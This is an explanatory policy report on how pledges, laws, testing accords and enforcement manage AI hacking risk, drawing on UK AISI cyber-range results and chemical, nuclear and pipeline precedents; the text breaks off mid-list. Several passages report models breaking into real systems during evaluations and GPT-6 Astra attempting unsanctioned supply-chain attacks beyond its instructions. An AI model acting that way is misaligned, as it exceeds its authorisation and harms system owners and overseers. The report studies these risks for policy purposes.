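# Voluntary and Binding Instruments for Managing AI Security Risk While Speeding Up Development

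## Security risk, the push for speed and the policy instruments

Many governments want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and want businesses and public services to adopt it, but they also want to limit the security risks that the most capable models create, above all in hacking. To pursue both aims, they use company pledges, government testing by agreement, state and national laws, purchasing conditions and export controls. Some of these instruments are voluntary, so a company may decline or leave without legal penalty, while others are binding and backed by fines, orders or criminal penalties. Most concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so they fall on a small number of companies.

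Timing is a large part of the difficulty. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, when the report was written. A good deal of evidence on hacking emerged over the next ten months.

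### What counts as a security risk

Security risk is the risk that a model helps attackers, that someone steals it, or that the model itself breaks into systems without permission.

Help to attackers is the form of security risk with the most evidence from everyday crime. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers had combined hacking software designed for testing defences with cheap open models, or with commercial models reached through illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This fits the agency's broader judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely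 to make them faster and more efficient. AI may also widen the pool of attackers, as the title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests. RAND's researchers also watched one model save time and money by exploiting another model's progress against a target. A system that is only partly repaired after a break-in may therefore be cheap to break into again.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, so anyone who steals a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot monitor their use or cut it off.

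Some developers publish their models' weights, and these open-weight models give a rough idea of what a thief would gain by stealing a closed model's weights. The technology site The Decoder reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines frontier models. On one simulated network attack, open models trailed the leading closed systems by about seven months, which suggests that a thief would gain perhaps half a year over someone who waited for a free download. A long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps at the frontier, so the lag could grow again.

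The remaining form of risk needs no human attacker, because an AI agent can attack systems without being told to. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a long series of steps towards a goal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI then tried to reproduce the behaviour safely by having a second AI model simulate every system in the scenario. It instructed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI found that the model attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks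 in simulations*, 2026). Some were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through outside software or services that it trusts. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the finding shows what the model attempts without them.

### The British tests of 2026

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its results are the clearest public evidence of why AI security risk became urgent. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

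Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model starts with some initial access and must gain full control. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

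AISI acknowledged that the April result had limits. The network had been built with deliberate weaknesses, nobody was defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Some people thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the dispute. The comparison is a reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because it means that two companies had reached the same level by the spring.

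AI cyber capability continued to improve without a new product. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A rule that requires one test before release would miss improvements of this kind.

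AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. These figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview also completed all six every time, so the tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

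The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. This time the builders planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

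How much this says about real networks depends on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in some detail:

- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. The runs therefore say nothing about whether the models could have avoided detection.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords and no internet connection, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting a foothold.
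- The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems and no real users. That leaves fewer ways in, and also less to search.
- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Because of the last condition, the result does not describe public use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is subject to refusals, filters and monitoring. It comes much closer to describing what someone could do with stolen weights.

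The setup error also bears on GPT-6.2 Astra's rating under OpenAI's safety framework, a published plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. One way for a model to reach the framework's top cyber level, "Critical", is to devise and carry out a novel end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI put the model at that level, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. On a strict reading, an attack that starts from a foothold is not quite end to end, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It also regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. The change was still strikingly fast, since in April the best model finished an easier, undefended network less than a third of the time. The NCSC's response, by Peter Haigh, was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive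 cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Why governments also want speed

The economic case for speed is the most widely shared. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of AI transforming economies and revitalising public services even in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which is about risks. Ministers who expect gains on that scale see each month of delay as a loss.

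Military advantage and competition with China weigh most heavily in Washington. The argument is roughly that AI will improve intelligence work, planning and weapons, and that whichever country leads in it will also set technical standards for others. On this view, if American rules slow American companies while Chinese companies keep going, the United States loses its lead and the world still gets the dangerous models from another supplier. The seven-month gap in AISI's tests gives this argument some force, since GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both Chinese. How much force depends on how long a given rule delays a company, since a six-month licensing process could use up most of a seven-month lead, while a two-week test would use up little of it.

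The final argument for speed is that defenders can use the same models to find and fix security flaws, so holding a model back also delays repairs. Over two weeks, AISI staff had a range of frontier models search a copy of the institute's research platform for mistakes. The models found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Software makers are doing the same on a much larger scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

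Whether speed helps defenders on balance is disputed. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow faster than automated defence. A hospital that learns of a flaw, for example, must test the patch and install it without breaking the systems its staff depend on, while an intruder does not have to worry about this. If Chismon is right, it matters who gets a new model first, and a short period of access for defenders alone could be more useful than either a general release or a general delay.

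### US policy from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to demand information from AI developers. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the weights and how the model had performed in adversarial testing. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal and called for a plan to achieve it.

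The result was America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It described a race in which the winner would gain economic and military benefits, and it proposed more than 90 federal actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and wider use of AI in the armed forces. It also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that had been the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The government had dropped a reporting duty but still wanted models tested. This approach continued in 2026, when the June order set up voluntary government testing of models with advanced cyber capabilities and six companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, at the White House.

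### Four questions for comparing instruments

Instruments with similar names can differ greatly in whom they cover, what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who violate them.

Describing Biden's order only as "binding" leaves out most of how it worked. The order required developers above a threshold of computing power to report to the Commerce Department, but it did not require them to pass any test or to hold back a model that did badly. The companies themselves ran most of the tests described in the reports. The order set no fine of its own, so any penalty for ignoring it depended on the older statute.

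Each question has its own pitfalls. Coverage can depend on computing power, revenue, measured capability or who signed, and a threshold that covered every dangerous model one year may miss a cheaper dangerous model the next. Requiring a company to publish a plan demands much less than requiring it to follow the plan. The checker may be the company itself, a government tester or an outside auditor, and a checker who depends on the company for access may see only what the company chooses to show. A fine that would ruin a small firm may be a minor expense for a large one, which might care far more about losing a government contract or a few weeks of sales.

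Policy instruments range from voluntary to binding, and an instrument can move along that range. Suppose a company promises to test its models for hacking ability before release. If nothing else backs the promise, the company can drop it and suffer only embarrassment. A government department can write the same promise into a purchase contract. The company can still refuse to sign, but if it signs and then skips the tests, it can lose the business or face a claim for damages. A legislature can go further and require every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, while letting each company decide what its framework contains. The European Union's code of practice is harder to place on the range, because companies choose whether to sign it but the duties it helps them meet under the EU's AI Act apply either way.

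## When companies keep costly promises

Testing a model for hacking ability and protecting its weights from theft both take staff, computing power and time. A company that has promised to do these things can save money by doing less of them, whether the promise is a pledge or a legal duty. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats breaking a rule as a decision with gains and losses, and economists often analyse such choices this way. Companies also keep promises out of conviction and break them through carelessness, so the approach is better for comparing instruments than for predicting what one company will do.

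### The compliance condition

A company that looks only at gains and losses complies when

C ≤ pF + R + B

- C is the cost of complying, which includes staff, computing and security measures, and also the profit lost if a model comes out later.
- p is the chance that an enforcer detects a violation and can prove it.
- F is the penalty that follows, such as a fine, a lost contract or an order to withdraw the model.
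- R is the reputational loss that the company avoids by complying, weighted by the chance that customers, investors or staff would otherwise find out.
- B is any direct benefit of complying, such as catching a flaw early or winning a customer who buys only tested models.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a slightly different version, in which a firm complies when the cost is below p(F + L) and L is the full reputational loss. The two versions agree if the same discovery triggers both losses, because R then equals pL. They differ when the breach becomes public some other way. For example, an employee might tell a journalist that the firm skipped tests, even though no regulator could prove it.

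For a purely voluntary pledge, F is zero, and often nobody checks compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had no penalties and no monitoring mechanism. Only R and B are left to cover the cost. A company will probably still take precautions that cost little or protect its own business, but it may not take expensive ones that mainly benefit strangers.

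The chance of detection depends on how much an inspector examines and how well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a defect in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor then has a 32% chance of catching any given defect in one audit, and a 69% chance over three annual audits. Suppose the firm saves a one-time $10 million by leaving the defect unfixed. If reputation plays no part, the fine must be at least $31 million to deter a firm that expects one audit, but only about $15 million if it expects three. The paper recommends better detection methods and better-chosen inspections over more auditors. Better methods alone would help only a little here, because even an auditor who never missed a defect in an inspected control would catch only 40% of defects per audit when inspecting 8 of 20 controls.

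An AI developer also has considerable control over what an auditor can see. In the model of *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), the company selling an AI system chooses how auditable to make it, and greater auditability makes evidence of a violation more likely. A company that expects penalties may therefore keep fewer records. Buyers or regulators in the model can limit this by imposing a minimum level of auditability. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI systems in use, rates industry self-regulation without an outside certifier as the weakest. Some of the technical checks it considers produce a certificate, but the certificate means little if the company being checked also vouches for it.

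The size of the penalty matters too. Under the policy in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance*, a civil penalty should at least recapture what the violator gained. EPA (1996) lists three sources of that gain: delaying an expense, avoiding it altogether, or taking business from competitors who complied. Recapturing the gain is enough if the agency catches every violator. If it catches one in four, a company that gains $10 million faces an expected penalty of only $2.5 million, and the fine would have to be $40 million before breaking the rule stopped being profitable. The EPA Science Advisory Board pointed out to the agency that, in theory, offenders respond to the chance of detection as well as to the severity of the punishment.

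### What a fine means to a large AI company

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A $1 million fine, the most California's frontier AI law allows per violation, equals about eight minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, the scale used in the EU's AI Act, equals about eleven days.

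A company deciding whether to delay a release weighs a fine against the profit it would lose through the delay, which these comparisons don't measure. It would not lose all its revenue, since its older models stay on sale, and it would save some of the costs of serving the new one.

Average profit is a poor guide to that figure, which is the difference between profit with a prompt release and profit with a late one. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 15%, which works out at about $28 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about 52 minutes of adjusted profit. But the adjustment leaves out stock-based pay and charges for a charitable programme. With those included, Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, which does not mean that a delay would have cost the company nothing.

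As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue, and half of the added revenue would be profit. A two-week delay would then cost about $129 million. A single $1 million fine could not outweigh that cost even if detection were certain, although a law that counts every user or every day as a separate violation could produce a much larger total. A fine of 3% of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, and a 6.4% chance of paying it would be enough to offset the cost of the delay.

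That last result depends on which year's turnover the law uses. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. A fine of 3% of four quarters at that level would be $168 million, and the chance of paying it would have to reach 77% before the expected fine outweighed the cost of the same delay. A fine based on a percentage of past turnover can therefore lag badly behind the size of a company growing this fast.

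The cost of delay could also be well above $129 million if customers sign long contracts with a competitor, or well below it if they wait two weeks. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, which suggests that it faces real competition for customers.

Penalties are also limited by what a company can pay, a problem lawyers call judgment-proofness. Damages beyond that amount give the company no further reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats this as one of the main reasons liability alone may fail for catastrophic AI risks. Trout works for an AI insurer, which has an interest in the conclusion, but the logic is standard. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could pay any of the fines discussed here,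 but it might not be able to cover damages from a long failure of hospitals or power networks.

### A testing game with two companies

When companies compete, what each one loses by testing depends on whether the other also tests. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to run a full set of security tests before releasing a model. The numbers below are payoffs in arbitrary units, where higher is better.

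| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A skips | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 2 each. Both would have preferred that they both test, which would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it means a company may sincerely support testing and still not do it.

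A law changes this outcome if a company that skips testing faces an expected penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 3 by testing and 2.5 by skipping if B tests, and 1 by testing and 0.5 by skipping if B skips. Testing is best whatever the other company does, so both test, get 3 and pay no penalty. If the expected penalty were exactly 1, testing and skipping would be equally good for each company. If it were below 1, both would still skip and risk a fine.

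If the law binds only A, A tests because the penalty would be worse. B skips, since it gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. A ends up with 1, less than the 2 it had without any law, and B gets the best result in the table. The public may benefit from half the industry testing, but A has a strong reason to lobby for repeal or to move. American worries about Chinese developers are essentially about this case. How much A loses depends on how easily B can take its customers.

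Two changes to the game make voluntary testing more plausible. The first is repetition. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other skips a test. A company that skips gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at least half as much as the one before, the losses at least equal the gain, so both can keep testing. This works only if each company can find out when the other skips, which is hard when tests are private.

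The other possible change is that customers come to distrust untested models. A company that skipped testing while the other tested might then get 2.5 instead of 4, so each would test only if it expected the other to test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a situation of this kind, in which a legal minimum removes the bad outcome. A fairly weak rule might be enough, since companies that expect one another to comply have no reason to break it.

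### The threat of future law and the enforcement pyramid

Even without a penalty, breaking a pledge can hurt a company if it makes a law more likely. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that regulators in Japan and Europe can use the threat of stricter rules to persuade companies to join voluntary environmental programmes. The 2023 AI pledges were also linked to future law, since the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

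A company that breaks a pledge keeps the savings, but a new law would fall on the whole industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this as a reason for free riding. Suppose that a law would lower each company's payoff by 10 units on the scale of the testing game, where skipping gains 1. In an industry of six firms, one firm's lapse might raise the chance of a law by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.5, so the firm would do better to keep its pledge. In an industry of 60, the lapse might raise the chance by only one point, an expected loss of 0.1. Frontier AI is closer to the six-firm example.

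Companies will work to avoid a law only if they expect it to be worse than the pledge, perhaps because of paperwork, lawsuits or badly written requirements. A law that simply made both companies test would raise their payoffs from 2 to 3, so they ought to welcome it. Companies also have to believe that the threatened law might pass. A government that rules out legislation, or blocks states from legislating, removes much of the pressure on companies to keep the pledges they have made to it.

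*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how soft and hard enforcement fit together. It describes a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should be resolved. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, then criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Persuasion is cheap and keeps goodwill, but it works partly because everyone knows the regulator can revoke a licence.

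They drew a second pyramid for whole systems of regulation, with self-regulation at the base and detailed commands with automatic punishment at the top. Enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state enforces them, is one step above the base. Laws that require AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it closely resemble this approach.

The pyramid fits AI less well because it requires intermediate penalties and time to escalate. If a regulator's only options are a trivial fine and a ban on a model that thousands of businesses depend on, companies may reasonably guess that it will never use the ban. A regulator can write to a factory about a faulty filter and come back next month, but once someone has stolen a model's weights or a company has published them, no later penalty can recover them.

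### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was close to an experiment in pledges without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

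King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of emissions, to test whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of a mild solvent, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

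Members tended to be large, well known and already more polluting than was normal for their sectors. Their relative performance then improved more slowly than that of non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against strongly asserting that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not sped up its members' progress. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same decade, so a trade association with no comparison group could have presented the programme as a success.

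Later studies had more years of data and accounted more directly for firms choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership from factors that should not themselves affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

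The same pair found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A different method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates point to fewer accidents.

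The compliance condition suggests why the programme might have worked for accidents and failed for pollution. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, so R and B are large. The harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people and attracts less notice. AI security risk includes both kinds of harm. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable asset, so it has its own reasons to guard them, though perhaps not well enough to protect everyone the thief might attack. When criminals use a model to break into a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

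The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2000 study, credits their work with prompting reform and says later research seemed to show a positive effect. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the certification requirement had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers examined management systems, and a company with an excellent one can still have high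 emissions. Anyone who proposes auditors for AI companies should ask what the auditors will measure and what happens to a company that fails.

The programme's codes resemble AI companies' safety frameworks quite closely, since both let a company choose its own targets and judge its own progress. The AI industry is much smaller, which should make free riding harder. But researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because a law already required companies to report their emissions. AI has no comparable public record of near misses, thefts and skipped tests, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for longer.

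### Nuclear operators and peer review

American nuclear operators are the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that operators accepted the institute because they recognised that one company's accident would affect them all. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute, comes from this idea.

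Much of the pressure comes from other operators. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. Operators also face financial pressure, because they must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums.

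Sources disagree about how much of the success is due to peer pressure. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed it to chief executives' involvement and to harsh but private reviews, and gave little credit to federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox put more weight on the NRC, which could punish a company that ignored its peers. INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout recounts that INPO once got two senior executives removed by giving the regulator damaging information. Operators who know of these cases do not need frequent reminders, so the infrequent use of federal power is weak evidence that it was unimportant.

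The evidence for INPO's effect is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Claims Journal reported that reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Well-run plants break down less, but running time is not a measure of safety. New federal rules and better equipment arrived in the same decades and could also have contributed. Because every operator joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with, unlike in the chemical industry. Insurance alone had not prevented the accident either, since, as Trout acknowledges, operators already had liability cover from an ordinary insurer.

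AI companies are in some ways well placed to copy the model. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could lead to public anger and strict rules for the rest. The obstacles are mostly commercial. Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed features of nuclear power that other industries may lack: one event that transformed the whole industry, regional companies that compete less with each other, almost identical technology, and no worries about secrets or intellectual property. Frontier AI has nearly none of these features. A peer reviewer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn very valuable commercial information, and antitrust law might limit what the two companies could agree to do about a third. Using government reviewers or independent staff could avoid some of these problems. When a US commission considered an INPO for offshore oil in 2010, its co-chairman said that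 any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal), which is also the more cautious reading of the nuclear case.

### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

Pipeline cybersecurity is closer to AI in subject, and there the government changed from guidance to orders within weeks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of US pipelines. Until 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines, which let operators decide which of their facilities were critical and so needed stronger protection. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities. The TSA had as few as one person working on pipeline security in 2014. In the compliance condition, F was zero and p was close to zero.

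On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a system that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, after criminals encrypted its business computers and demanded a ransom. The company paid them about $4.4 million. They had got in through a remote-access account that needed only a password. Before the attack, the TSA had asked Colonial to take part in a voluntary cybersecurity review, but the company put it off, citing the pandemic and an office move.

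The TSA issued its first binding directive before the end of the month. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a coordinator available at any time, and compare their practices with guidelines they had previously been free to ignore. A second directive in July required specific technical protections. Operators complained that it was too rigid for industrial equipment that cannot simply be switched off and updated, and in July 2022 the TSA rewrote it. The new version specified required results, such as keeping an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline controls, and let each operator propose how to achieve them, subject to the agency's approval.

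The change gave the TSA information and legal authority to compel operators to act, both of which it had lacked. It is much harder to establish whether the change made pipelines safer. Comparing incident counts before and after does not help, because operators previously had no general duty to report incidents. Enforcement was also imperfect, and in 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, called for better tracking and follow-up of what operators had done under the directives. The attack itself presumably frightened many operators into spending more even without an order, so any improvement cannot be attributed to the directives alone.

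The pipeline case is most useful to AI as a guide to protecting model weights, where the measures are largely familiar, such as strong logins, separated networks and monitoring. A regulator could order those now with some confidence. The case is a weaker guide to testing models for dangerous abilities, since experts still disagree about which tests are adequate and a detailed rule might be out of date within months. Pipeline operators also had no competitor ready to take their customers while they installed better logins, so they did not face the competitive pressure in the testing game.

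## Company pledges since 2023 and how far they were kept

AI companies have made three rounds of joint pledges to governments: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, another set at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the accord of September 2026. Companies face no fines for breaking any of them. It is hard to tell how far companies have kept these pledges because researchers can rarely inspect their servers. Most of the evidence is about what companies disclose, which can differ from what they promised and what they did. A company may guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it, or publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore.

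### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration secured the first pledges in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text was three pages long. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the companies promised to:

- test their models for dangers such as help with hacking or weapons, using both their own staff and outsiders
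- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights with cybersecurity, safeguards against disloyal staff and limits on access
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how safe they are
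- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments on testing, information sharing, securing model weights and outside reporting of vulnerabilities bear most directly on security risk. Some of the others were too vague to break. For example, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy, with no standard for how much they had to do.

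The scope also left gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful than those then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it exempted any new model less powerful than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own most powerful model. This brought in companies behind the frontier but still excluded a cheaper, less powerful model released after a company's flagship.

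### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. Their main promise was to write and publish a safety framework. In it, each company would set the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would test whether a model had reached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

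These frameworks consist largely of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security before releasing the model. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that published a framework after the summit, although Anthropic and OpenAI already had early versions. Their names vary, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

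Rules with stated thresholds were an improvement on the 2023 pledges because outsiders have a better chance of noticing when a company breaks them. But each company wrote its own thresholds and could rewrite them whenever it liked.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord took about a week to arrange. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, and the companies signed at the White House on September 29.

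The administration was under pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

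The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, though the White House's later statements list SpaceX, another of his companies, instead. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in 2023 but did not sign this time, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed the text. No Chinese developer signed either, so the accord does not cover the developers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheap open models in the British tests.

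Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general):

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
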